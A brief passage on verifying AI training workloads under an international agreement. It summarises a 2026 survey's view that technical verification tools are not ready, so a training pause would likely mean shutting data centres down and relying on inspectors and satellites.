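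An international agreement would need all of this to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David thinks better verification tools would allow the data centres to start up again.
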